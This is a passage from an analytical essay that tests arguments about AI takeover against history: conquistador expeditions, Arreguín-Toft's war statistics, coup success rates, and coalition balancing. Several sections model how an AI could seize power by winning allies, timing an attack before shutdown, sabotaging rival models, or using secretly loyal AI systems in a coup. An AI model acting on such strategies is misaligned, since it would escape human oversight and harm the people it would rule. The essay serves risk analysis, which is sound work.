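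Native people also supplied some of the cunning. Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* quotes Carballo as saying that they were coaching Cortés "all the time". The Totonacs, his first allies, told him about the Tlaxcaltecs and supplied scouts. Much of his diplomacy went through Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom Maya rulers had given him. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes her as critical to making the alliances. The third lesson, that a conqueror can begin with very little information, therefore holds only if someone who has the information is willing to share it.

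Kokotajlo accepts that Cortés's allies did most of the fighting. In the discussion after his talk, he puts them at 98% of Cortés's army, and he treats this as support for his model, because winning allies is how a small force becomes a large one. This is a good answer to the people he was arguing against, since Cortés never had more power of his own than the rest of Mexico combined, and Spain still came to rule it.

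The size of Cortés's original band hardly matters if tens of thousands of soldiers were already looking for a way to defeat the Aztecs. As a precedent, the conquest shows that a newcomer with an unusual weapon can tip the balance between two large and nearly equal sides, but not that the newcomer could have beaten either side alone.

### From alliance to rule

The war in 1521 was mainly local. It is a precedent for takeover because the outsiders, rather than the Tlaxcaltecs, eventually ruled the country.

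Carballo's explanation is that the two sides understood their alliance differently. A Mexican city that defeated another usually collected tribute and left the local rulers alone. The Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to expect anything else from Spain, which wanted direct control of politics, religion and the economy. They lost power gradually, keeping partial self-government for the rest of the century and helping Spain in further conquests from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. By the time Spain's aims were obvious, it had many more people in Mexico, and the Tlaxcaltecs could no longer ally with the Aztecs instead.

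Peru is a better example of a small force winning. Pizarro had no native army with him when he captured Atahualpa, and his 168 men overcame an escort of thousands. However, the escort was largely unarmed and did not expect an attack. In Hughes's salvo model, a small force has its best chance in this kind of fight, because the first strike can decide the outcome before the other side responds.

The empire was also easier to take over than its population suggests. Lakeman estimates that there were about 100,000 ethnic Incas in an empire of up to 10 million, so a minority of about 1% was already governing everyone else. The conquered peoples were used to obeying governors from elsewhere. Pizarro had to replace those at the top, and at first he kept much of the system below them.

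Even so, Pizarro needed allies to keep what he had taken. During Manco Inca's siege of Cuzco in 1536, fewer than 1,000 Andean allies fought for the Spaniards at first, but later more than 4,000 did, as Inca nobles changed sides. Restall thinks Pizarro's forces would probably have died there without these allies.

The East India Company won Bengal in a similar way two centuries later. Kokotajlo cites the Battle of Plassey in 1757 as another victory by a heavily outnumbered European force. Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, and the ruler of Bengal had around 50,000. But Clive had already made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, and much of the Bengali army stood by during the battle, so the ratio of about 17 to 1 overstates the odds Clive faced. The Company then made Mir Jafar ruler, and within eight years it was collecting Bengal's taxes itself.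 Plassey is good evidence that a company can gain control of a country by making a deal with insiders, which may be more relevant to AI than how Clive fought the battle.

### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, made the most serious objection to the essay soon after it appeared. He argued that Old World diseases, above all smallpox, had destroyed the American empires and that European technology and strategy had mattered relatively little. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases that killed Native Americans. If Barnett is right, the conquests are a reason to study whether an AI could cause a pandemic, but they are weak evidence about whether it could outwit us.

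Kokotajlo replied that disease could not have made enough difference to the odds. Ten million Incas outnumbered Pizarro's men by about 60,000 to 1. If an epidemic had killed 90% of them, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards by about 6,000 to 1. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps less than 10% of its strength, because its chain of command collapses, its farms fail and the survivors can't organise a defence.

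The two men therefore disagreed mainly about what an epidemic does to coordination, and there is some evidence on this. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage and allied with Tlaxcala. It killed Moctezuma's successor and a great many others, but the Aztecs still held Tenochtitlan for nearly three months in 1521 against a huge army. Manco Inca raised a major rebellion several years after smallpox had gone through Peru, so neither society had stopped functioning. The disease also killed many of the Spaniards' allies, but very few Spaniards.

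In Peru, smallpox may have mattered most because it killed the emperor, Huayna Capac, and his chosen heir, after which two of his other sons fought a four-year civil war. Barnett cited estimates that the disease killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years, but Lakeman gives about 200,000 deaths for the epidemic before Pizarro's invasion, which would be only 2% or 2.5% of the population. An epidemic of that size could hardly have weakened the empire's armies much by itself, but the civil war could have.

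Kokotajlo initially conceded part of the point. He added a caveat limiting the essay's conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but argued that such times are common. The Inca case partly supports him, since Lakeman reports that the Incas expected their princes to fight over the throne. But Huayna Capac had reigned for 34 years before the four-year civil war. If that was typical, an expedition that arrived at a random time would have found a civil war only about one time in ten.

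He later withdrew the caveat after writing down predictions and then reading what he called three giant history books. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%. Even a 10% chance would support the claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, but most attempts would fail. One of his main sources was William Prescott's history from the 1840s, which is a poor guide to this question because historians did not take the role of disease seriously until well into the twentieth century. The caveat was reasonable, at least for Peru, and he probably should have kept it.

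Kokotajlo also answered Barnett with the example of Afonso, who won without the help of a plague. This does show that disease was not necessary for a small European force to beat larger ones. Barnett objected that Afonso took ports rather than civilisations. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca, which Afonso captured in 1511, was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had.

Both points are correct, and the difference between a port and an empire matters. The political scientist Jason Sharman has argued that Europeans had no general military advantage in this period. His article *Myths of military revolution* points out that their overseas expeditions lacked the large armies and new tactics that had changed warfare in Europe. The publisher's summary of his book *Empires of the Weak*, carried by the London Review Bookshop, says Europeans controlled the sea because the great Asian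 powers cared mostly about land. If so, the strongest states in the region were not trying very hard to keep what Afonso took.

A StrategyPage review of the book adds that between about 1500 and 1800 Europeans created notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease helped them. In Africa and Asia, where disease worked against them, they mostly held small areas on the coast. Kokotajlo had made a similar point about Africa in reply to Barnett, arguing that if illness kept Europeans out, their failure there is weak evidence about their technology or cunning. But this leaves few cases in which a small force conquered a large land empire without help from disease. The best is probably Bengal, which came 250 years later.

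### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his examples. He argues that three conquerors from one corner of Europe are very unlikely to have all succeeded by luck within a few decades. He also says that these were not a few successes among many failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean to conquer.

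His discovery of Afonso gives this some support. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be others like them around the same time, and found one after about 20 minutes of searching. But a search for successful conquerors leaves out the unsuccessful ones. When an audience member at his talk asked about failures, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. Bad weather and poor planning stopped Pizarro's first voyage, in 1524. On his second, which began in 1526, supplies ran out and most of the men went back to Panama. Pizarro went on with 13 volunteers and eventually reached Tumbes, a city on the Inca coast.

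Several of the failures deserve more attention than this:

| Leader | Target | European force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–21 | Aztec empire | About 500, later 1,000 | Conquest |
| Pizarro, 1532–72, with successors | Inca empire | 168 at first | Conquest |
| Afonso, 1511 | Malacca | About 1,000 | Captured the city |
| Afonso, 1513 | Aden | Probably more than 1,000 | Failed |
| Narváez, 1528 | Florida | About 300 inland | Four survivors |
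| Hernando de Soto, 1539–43 | North American southeast | More than 600 | About half died |
| Pedro de Valdivia, 1540–53, and successors | Chile | About 150 at first | Lost the south |
| King Sebastian, 1578 | Morocco | About 20,000 | Army destroyed |

Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 to look for an empire to conquer. He lost contact with his ships, and hunger, disease, shipwreck and local resistance killed nearly everyone who had marched inland. Four survivors reached Spanish Mexico in 1536.

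De Soto is a harder case for Kokotajlo's explanation, because he had plenty of experience. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, and in North America he used the same method, repeatedly taking chiefs hostage to get food and porters. In 1540 one of these hostages, Tascalusa, led him into an ambush in which he lost many horses and most of his supplies. De Soto died of a fever two years later. He had found many separate chiefdoms and no empire, so capturing a ruler gave him power only over that ruler's people.

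Leaving out these two expeditions because there was no empire for them to take restricts the reference class to places where capturing one man might give the invaders control of a whole country, which is a large part of why conquest could succeed. The exclusion is fair if the aim is to find out how conquistadors did against empires.

That reason doesn't exclude the Mapuche of southern Chile, since Spain wanted their land and fought them for generations. They had no emperor or capital. In 1553 they killed the Spanish governor, Valdivia. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and had learned how the Spaniards used horses. The Mapuche soon had their own cavalry. An uprising that began in 1598 drove the Spaniards out of their mainland towns south of the Biobío River, and most of the region stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied it in the 1880s. Given enough time, opponents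 can copy the weapons and methods that made a conqueror dangerous.

Afonso's failure to take Aden complicates one of Kokotajlo's three examples. The city stood near the entrance to the Red Sea, so Portugal needed it to close the old trade route to Egypt. Afonso attacked in 1513, but his scaling ladders broke under the weight of his men, and he had to withdraw. His plan was therefore still incomplete that year, and merchants went on using the Red Sea.

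The Portuguese suffered their worst defeat in Morocco, where their force was not small. King Sebastian invaded in 1578 with about 20,000 men and a deposed sultan as his ally, so he too was trying to exploit a local quarrel. The Moroccans killed him and destroyed his army at Alcácer Quibir, and two years later the king of Spain took the Portuguese throne. Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak* calls North Africa a black hole for both Portugal and the Habsburgs, who sent huge numbers of men and spent huge sums there. It is easy to find a local ally who wants help, but Sebastian's had few followers left, while the Tlaxcaltecs were useful to Cortés because they already had an army.

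The table is not a random sample, so the share of successes in it means little. Estimating victory rates across many wars would require a much larger set of cases. The table does show that failures were not rare and that some happened in populated areas.

### The conquistadors as the stronger side

Kokotajlo wants to show that an AI with modest advantages could win, so his argument depends on the conquistadors' advantages having been modest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the same history to illustrate an overwhelming advantage. It warns that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as helpless against it as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors. The conquistadors are Goliath in this comparison, because they stand for a state so far ahead that its rivals can only submit. The paper calls this a strategic monopoly, which is close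 to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

Evidence supports both descriptions. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, which the Aztecs had never seen. Steel weapons and cavalry had been common in Europe and Asia since ancient times, so in some respects the Spanish lead was many centuries. If the lead is measured that way, Kokotajlo's second lesson is wrong, and an AI might need a very large lead to repeat what Cortés did.

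But the Spaniards did not have an overwhelming advantage when they fought alone. Tlaxcaltec soldiers reportedly cut off horses' heads with a single stroke of an obsidian blade, and many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for local quilted cotton, which was lighter and nearly as good. The Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan in 1520. A country whose superintelligence gave it only a similar advantage could lose to a determined opponent, and would do much better with allies.

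The two comparisons also lead to different advice. If Kokotajlo is right, people should worry about AI systems that still look weak, especially ones that are good at winning allies. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about the leading state, and propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, using cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, attacks on its data centres.

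The Tlaxcaltecs could have destroyed Cortés in 1519, when he was dangerous but still weak. They let him live because they thought he would be useful against the Aztecs, their older enemy. Governments that discover a rival's AI project may reason the same way and prefer getting a share of it to destroying it.

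## How often the weaker side wins wars and coups

The conquests of Mexico and Peru show that a small force can win, but estimating how often requires counting the defeats too. In the best-known count of wars between very unequal sides, the stronger side has won about 70% of the time since 1800. Attempted coups have succeeded about half the time. Neither figure gives the chance that a small AI force would defeat humanity, because the weaker side in most of the wars was defending its own country, and coup plotters nearly always start with positions inside the state.

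### Why famous upsets cannot give a probability

A book about ten small forces that defeated much larger ones doesn't show how often small forces win. Ten wins would be a 50% success rate if 20 small forces tried, but only 1% if 1,000 tried.

If writers are more likely to record a small force's victory than its defeat, counting both will still overstate how often small forces win. Suppose 1,000 small forces fight and 50 win, a rate of 5%. If chroniclers describe 80% of the victories and 4% of the defeats, the record contains 40 victories and 38 defeats. A historian who counts them all will conclude that small forces win about half their battles. These percentages are invented, but nobody knows the real ones for ancient or medieval wars, so historians cannot correct for the bias.

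A better method is to define a type of conflict in advance and then count every case of it, whoever won.

### Arreguín-Toft's count of wars

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied how often the weaker side has won wars since 1800. His 2001 article *How the Weak Win Wars* listed 197 wars, and his 2005 book of the same name extended the list to 200. Most came from the Correlates of War project, a standard database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year.

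He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halved the stronger side's total, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if that side still had at least five times the power of the other. The stronger side therefore had at least ten times the other's power before the halving.

This is less lopsided than it sounds, because the measure multiplies two numbers. A country with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers qualifies. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and about 2.5 million in its armed forces, against 19 million and 256,000 for North Vietnam. Both American figures were about ten times North Vietnam's, which gives a ratio of about 50 to 1 after the halving. The Incas, by comparison, outnumbered Pizarro's men by tens of thousands to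 one.

The measure also leaves out technology. Arreguín-Toft lists the Second Opium War (1856–60) as a failure for the stronger side. Britain and France won that war, so he must have ranked China as the stronger side because of its huge population. The first war between China and Japan (1894–95) is a similar case. These victories are relevant to the takeover argument because they are evidence that better-equipped forces can beat larger ones, but they are weak evidence of how poorly equipped underdogs fare.

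Overall, stronger sides won 71.5% of the 200 wars and weaker sides 28.5%, or 57 wars. The weaker side's share rose in every half-century:

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The count of victories for the weaker side includes stalemates and wars that were still going on. For example, the Korean War counts as a loss for the stronger side, although it ended with the border close to where it had started.

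### How strategy affects the result

Arreguín-Toft thinks the result depends mainly on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy is meant to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army, while an indirect strategy is meant to destroy its will to fight. A weaker side using an indirect strategy wages guerrilla warfare, in which small groups avoid pitched battles and wear the enemy down. The guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population willing to give them food and information. A stronger side using an indirect strategy resorts to what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, such as killing civilians or bombing targets of no military value.

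His theory predicts these winners:

| | Weaker side defends directly | Weaker side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side attacks directly | Stronger side | Weaker side |
| Stronger side uses barbarism | Weaker side | Stronger side |

The stronger side should win quickly when both sides use the same approach, because nothing impedes its power. If the approaches differ, the war should drag on until the stronger side's public or ruling elite loses patience. Wars with opposite approaches did last longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69 years for wars with the same approach.

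The results also fit the prediction. Weaker sides won 23.2% of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach, and 63.6% of the 22 in which they used opposite approaches. The total of 200 includes another 27 wars, many of them colonial wars or revolts, for which information about strategy is missing. Weaker sides won eight of these.

The 63.6% comes from only 14 victories in 22 wars. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 43% to 80%, so the data don't show whether such weaker sides win more often than they lose. The interval for the same-approach wars is much narrower, about 17% to 31%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

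Some of the 14 victories are also debatable. One is the Yakima War (1855–58) in the American northwest, after which the United States confined the Yakama people to a reservation. Another is East Timor in 1974–75, although Indonesia invaded the territory in December 1975 and held it until 1999. Counting both as defeats lowers the weaker side's share from 64% to 55%.

Other wars are hard to place in either group. Arreguín-Toft splits the American war in Vietnam into four contests. American bombing failed against the North's air defences and American sweeps failed against guerrillas, but American troops won the conventional battles and a campaign to kill the guerrillas' leaders succeeded. In a note to his 2001 article, he classes the war as a whole as one fought with opposite approaches, but in the appendix he lists it under the same approach. Moving one war changes the percentages very little,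 but classifying a war can take a lot of judgment.

### Other explanations for weak victories

Andrew Mack gave the main rival explanation in a 1975 article, *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. He argued that the weaker side has more at stake because it is fighting for survival, while the stronger side can lose and carry on much as before. The stronger side's citizens, or rival members of its elite, therefore become unwilling to support the war long before its army has lost.

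Arreguín-Toft objects that powerful states sometimes care a great deal about distant wars. Britain fought the Boers, settlers of mostly Dutch descent in southern Africa, partly because it thought control of the Cape sea route protected India. He also argues that Mack's theory does not explain why some unequal wars end quickly, or why weaker sides have won more often over time, since the stakes should have been just as unequal in 1820 as in 1970.

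But Vietnam supports Mack more than Arreguín-Toft allows. By Arreguín-Toft's own account, American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, and the United States left in 1973 because public opinion had turned against the war. Adrien Schu, who reviewed the book in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »*, argues that this makes each side's will to continue the deciding factor. Schu adds that the Soviet Union also left Afghanistan after switching to barbarism against guerrillas, although the theory predicts that the stronger side will win in such cases.

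Strategy does not explain much of the rise in weaker sides' victories either. The two sides used opposite approaches in 5.9% of wars in 1800–49 and 22.2% in 1950–98, an increase of about 16 percentage points. Weaker sides did about 40 points better in such wars, so the change in strategy should have raised their overall share of victories by 0.16 × 40, or between 6 and 7 points. Their share rose by 39 points. Schu found that most of the remaining increase came from wars where both sides used the same approach. Weaker sides won 7% of these in the first half of the nineteenth century and 32% between 1950 and 2003.

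Something else must have changed, possibly the amount of outside support. Many weaker sides received weapons or money from a great power during the Cold War. Arreguín-Toft found that even weaker sides with no such support were three times as likely to win when the two sides used opposite approaches as when they used the same one. Support therefore does not account for the effect of strategy, but it could still account for part of the trend. Nationalism may also have made conquered peoples more willing to go on fighting.

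Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson suggested in 2009 that modern armies had become worse at fighting insurgents. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched and got much of their food locally, so they had to deal with the people around them. Mechanised armies travel in vehicles and carry their own supplies, which makes it harder for them to tell insurgents from civilians. The timing fits, because armies mechanised after the First World War. But colonial empires were also losing legitimacy in those decades, so the two causes are hard to separate.

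Finally, the weaker side was usually fighting at home. Defenders know the ground and have nowhere else to go, and they only have to survive until the invader leaves. The political scientist T. V. Paul identified 20 wars since 394 BC that the weaker side started, and only 11 are among Arreguín-Toft's 197. Paul's list may leave out some revolts, which guerrillas often start themselves, but in most of the 197 wars the weaker side was clearly resisting a stronger attacker.

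The AI takeover argument is about a weaker side that attacks, so the high success rate of weak defenders is poor evidence for it. The coalition argument fits these wars better, because people would be defending their own cities and power supplies against the strongest AI.

### Who chooses to fight, and what counts as winning

Even a complete list of wars has a selection effect, because countries often avoid wars they expect to lose. Suppose 100 weak states each receive an ultimatum from a stronger neighbour. Eighty give in, and the 20 with the best terrain and allies fight. If six of those win, weaker sides win 30% of the wars but only 6% of the disputes. The bias can also go the other way, since a strong state may decide not to invade a country where it expects to get stuck.

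A capable AI that could choose when to attack would presumably wait for good odds, which would give it a better chance of success than a typical small force has. An AI that expected people to shut it down soon might attack at much worse odds, like a weak state that fights because surrender would be fatal.

Weak sides also choose how to fight, which makes it harder to tell whether a strategy works. Suppose 20 of 100 weak sides have mountains and a friendly population and win 60% of their wars, while the other 80 win 20%, however they fight. If only the first 20 choose guerrilla warfare, guerrillas will win three times as often as conventional defenders, even though the strategy made no difference. Arreguín-Toft's figures probably reflect this effect in part, since he says that guerrillas need sanctuary and popular support.

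The other difficulty is that the weaker side can win a war without overthrowing the stronger one. The United States lost in Vietnam and kept its government, its cities and nearly all its power. In most of the 14 victories with opposite approaches, the weaker side was trying to drive out a foreign ruler or win independence, and the stronger side could withdraw. The clearest exception is Cuba, where Fidel Castro landed with about 80 men in 1956 and took over the state a little over two years later.

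An AI trying to take over the world would have to overthrow those in power, as Castro did. It could not win by making the war too damaging for humanity to continue, because people have nowhere to withdraw to. They would have as much at stake as the weaker side in Mack's theory, and they would start with most of the soldiers and weapons.

### Gladwell's version

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularised these figures in a 2009 *New Yorker* article and later in his book *David and Goliath*. In his account, the weaker side wins 28.5% of the time, but 63.6% of the time when it recognises its weakness and chooses an unconventional strategy. His other examples include a girls' basketball team with little skill that defended the whole court instead of half of it and beat much better teams.

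The 28.5% in this comparison covers all the wars, including those with opposite approaches, so the 63.6% should be compared with 23.2% instead. The 63.6% figure also differs from the success rate of unconventional underdogs, because it includes any wars in which the weaker side defended itself conventionally against an indirect strategy. It leaves out guerrillas who faced barbarism, such as the Boers in the later part of their war, when Britain put civilians in concentration camps. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in the camps, and Britain won the war. A guerrilla leader cannot ensure that the two sides' approaches stay opposite, because the enemy can change its approach too.

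The 63.6% figure makes more sense as a description of the few weaker sides that were in a position to fight unconventionally. If any weaker side could raise its chances that high just by choosing to fight that way, it would be better to be weak than strong.

One of Gladwell's examples involves AI. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed a fleet for a naval war game in the early 1980s and won the tournament. It chose huge numbers of nearly defenceless ships and sank its own vessels when they were damaged, which no human player had thought of doing. Eurisko started with few assumptions about how a navy should behave, so it found gaps in the rules that people had overlooked. Its victory is some evidence that an AI could find a surprising plan, but the game had fixed rules, and the opponents could not rebuild their fleets once they saw what it was doing.

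### How a few people take over a state

In 1974 Portuguese officers tired of fighting colonial wars overthrew their government in a day. Portugal soon left Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique, where guerrillas had been fighting for about a decade. Those two withdrawals account for two of the 14 victories.

A coup can work this quickly because the plotters do not have to defeat the army. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study based largely on coups in Ghana, Naunihal Singh argues that most officers want to avoid a civil war within the army and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters seize the broadcasting station and other key points, and capture the leader if they can, partly to make their victory look certain. If everyone believes the coup has succeeded, nobody wants to resist it, so it succeeds.

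Suppose an army has 100 units and the plotters control five. Each of the other 95 commanders will support whichever side seems more likely to win. If they all think the coup has a 40% chance of succeeding, they stay loyal and it fails. If a confident broadcast raises their estimate to 60%, they all go along with it, even though the plotters still have only five units of their own. Together the loyal commanders could easily crush the coup, but each is afraid to resist alone, which is the same stag hunt that makes coalitions difficult.

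A coup can fail when the plotters leave others in doubt about who is in control. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and announced that they were in charge. But they did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, who publicly defied them from central Moscow. Army units hesitated, and the coup collapsed after three days.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They began with 14 earlier datasets and rejected hundreds of events as riots, insurgencies, assassinations or rumours.

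The definition excludes popular uprisings and foreign invasions, so the 49.7% success rate applies only to people who already had some power within the state. Holding power for seven days is also a very low standard for success compared with the permanent control that a singleton would have.

Selection effects are at least as serious for coups as they are for wars. Failure may mean prison or death, so, as *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out, nobody stages a coup without some assurance of success. The paper counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). Plotters therefore attempted a coup in about 4% of country-years and succeeded in about 2%. In the other 96%, potential plotters may have been content, or they may have judged their chances too poor to try.

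The success rate also depends on how far a plan has to get before it counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. About 54% of the coups that went ahead succeeded, but including the conspiracies lowers the figure to 41%. Including undiscovered plots would lower it further. But governments sometimes invent plots as an excuse for repression, which is one reason Powell and Thyne left plots out.

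Powell and Thyne provisionally added a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and said that substantial revisions to their data would follow.

### AI-enabled coups

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson works at Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. His 2025 interview on the AI research podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, begins with how people stage coups without AI.

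A traditional plotter needs cooperation from people who could refuse. The report's concern is that AI systems loyal to one leader could do those people's work. As quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), the report warns that a few company executives or officials could have sole access to the most capable systems. Someone could also build in a secret loyalty, so that a system appears to serve the public while working for a small group. Because developers might produce an entire AI workforce from a few systems, compromising those few could compromise all of it.

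In the earlier example, the plotters started with five units out of 100 and had to persuade the rest. If AI systems with the same secret loyalty ran 60 of the units, the plotters would start with a majority and hardly need to persuade anyone. But AI could also make coups harder. If the systems reliably obeyed the law, plotters could not bluff them into switching sides by broadcasting that everyone else already had.

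The same route might be open to an AI acting for itself. *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, treats the danger as similar to that of an AI takeover. One commenter argues that a human coup would make an AI takeover more likely, because the plotter would have to trust the AI systems and could not easily use people to keep them under control. The plotter would then be in much the same position as the Bengal commander who took his ruler's throne with the East India Company's help and soon lost control to the Company.

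Coups are probably the closest historical match for a takeover by an AI that people have already deployed inside armies and governments, but they are a poor match for an AI that starts outside those institutions. The historical success rate also applies to one country at a time. If ten coups each had an independent 50% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about once in 1,000 tries. But coups that exploited the same hidden flaw in the same AI system would not be independent, and might nearly all succeed or fail together.

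## Coalitions of weaker powers against the strongest

Coups often succeed because people who could stop them fail to act together. The coalition argument assumes that the opponents of a powerful AI would coordinate better. Weaker states have often combined against the strongest one, a practice political scientists call balancing. One such coalition brought down Napoleon after five others had failed. Outside modern Europe, however, one state has often come to dominate its neighbours, partly because they fought one another and accepted its bribes.

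### Why rivals might combine

Beren Millidge takes his model from strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which players build competing empires. A larger empire has more cities and does more research, so it can raise better armies and take still more land. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually stays ahead, but human opponents notice and join forces against the leader. Long games between people tend to settle into two alliances of almost equal strength.

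Millidge expects advanced AI systems to act like the human players. Rivals who understand how an early lead will grow have good reason to contain the leader while their combined strength still exceeds the leader's. They don't have to like one another or share any goals, as long as each sees that it will lose alone.

A coalition fails if the leader can win before the others combine, which depends partly on the size of its lead and how fast it improves itself. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of five equal rivals and doubles its capability every three months. By the time they reach its starting level, it is four times as strong as any of them but weaker than all five together. If it doubles every month instead, it is 64 times as strong as each and about 13 times as strong as all five together. Millidge leans towards the slower case, because training a new model takes three to six months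 and further improvements seem to bring diminishing returns. He admits that an AI able to learn new skills without retraining could improve much faster.

The balance between attack and defence matters too, since a leader might sabotage its rivals instead of outgrowing them. It could break into their computers and delete their models, or hide small errors in their code. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce such a contest to a simple condition. The leader disables a rival if

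attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the rival is behind. If the lag is 60 days and the leader needs six days to attack, it wins before the rival is even ready to begin a defence. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes three, the rival is safe by day 18.

Millidge thinks defenders generally have the advantage in cyberspace, though he suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards giving attackers the advantage, at least when neither side has invested much, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. Both expect more rivals to make the leader's task harder, because it would have to meet the condition against each of them while dividing its effort. An AI that isn't sure it is the leader also has reason to build defences first, in case another strikes.

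In a footnote, Millidge warns that coalitions form more easily in games than they did in history. Players can talk instantly and mostly want to win, whereas rulers had difficulty communicating and often had other goals. He thinks coalitions became the main obstacle to would-be conquerors only in Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. AI systems could communicate as easily as players do, but they might use that ability to bargain with the leader instead of fighting it.

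### A growth race

A coalition that starts out stronger can lose its advantage by waiting. Suppose the leader has 40% of all power and grows eightfold a year, which means doubling every four months. The rest have 60% and grow fourfold, doubling every six months. After t years their strengths are

leader: 40 × 8ᵗ

coalition: 60 × 4ᵗ

The two sides are equally strong when 2ᵗ = 1.5, after about seven months (0.585 years), when each has a strength of 135. By the end of the year the leader has 320 and the coalition 240. A coalition that intends to use its superior strength therefore has to do so in the first seven months.

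If only half the coalition takes part, it starts with 30 against the leader's 40. To match the leader, it needs two-thirds of its members' strength at the start, 79% after three months and 94% after six, so a coalition that negotiates for half a year can lose almost no one without falling behind. A member that joins the leader does twice as much damage as one that stays out, so the leader matches the coalition at the start if a third of the coalition's strength stays out or a sixth changes sides.

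The growth rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the coalition grew sixfold a year, the leader would need about 17 months to catch up, and if both sides grew at the same rate, it never would. At the original rates, even a leader that began with 20% would overtake the other 80% in two years. A larger combined share gives a slower-growing coalition more time before the leader overtakes it, but the coalition still has to use that time.

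### How much power one agent usually holds

Starting the leader at 40% is arguably realistic, though it may seem generous to the coalition. Wealth among people, revenue among companies and power among countries are all very unequal, yet one agent rarely has more than 80% of the total. The United States, the world's largest economy, produces about a quarter of global output. If AI systems follow the same pattern, the strongest will have a large share of the total, but less than its rivals combined.

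Inequality of this kind can still leave one agent with a majority. Suppose there are ten AIs, and the second has half as much power as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The leader then has 34% of the total. If power instead falls with the square of rank, so that the second has a quarter as much and the third a ninth, the leader has 65%. Nobody knows which pattern AI will follow, and data about companies or countries can't settle it.

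A critic can also choose a different reference class, such as animal species, among which humans have nearly all the power to decide what happens to the others. Several AIs might also act as a single agent, especially if they are copies of one program, in which case counting them separately would understate the leader's share of power. Supporters of the argument reply that AIs would probably get better at acting together gradually, which would give people time to notice power becoming concentrated. Noticing would help only if people were able and willing to respond.

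A takeover requires less than the argument implies. The leader in the growth race had only 40% and could win immediately if half its opponents stayed out of the fight. Several historical leaders started with a smaller share and ended up controlling most of the countries around them.

### Balancing outside modern Europe

For a long time, the main evidence that states balance against a dominant power came from modern Europe. Kenneth Waltz, whose work made the theory especially influential, thought it applied everywhere and wrote that "hegemony leads to balance". Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested this claim with eight case studies from other places and periods, including the Assyrian empire, ancient India, the rise of Rome and Mesoamerica before Columbus. They report that the outcome was hegemony "over and over again". The three editors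 and six other scholars also published the comparison as an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007).

Hegemony in these studies means that one state controls the foreign policy of most of the others. The hegemon doesn't have to conquer them all, and even Rome had powerful independent neighbours such as the Parthian Empire. None of these hegemons was a singleton, so the record is better evidence that a leading state can overcome local coalitions than that one could take over the world. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) describes a review essay that concludes that strong versions of the theory don't fit the evidence. A weaker version, in which states try to balance but often fail, might fit it.

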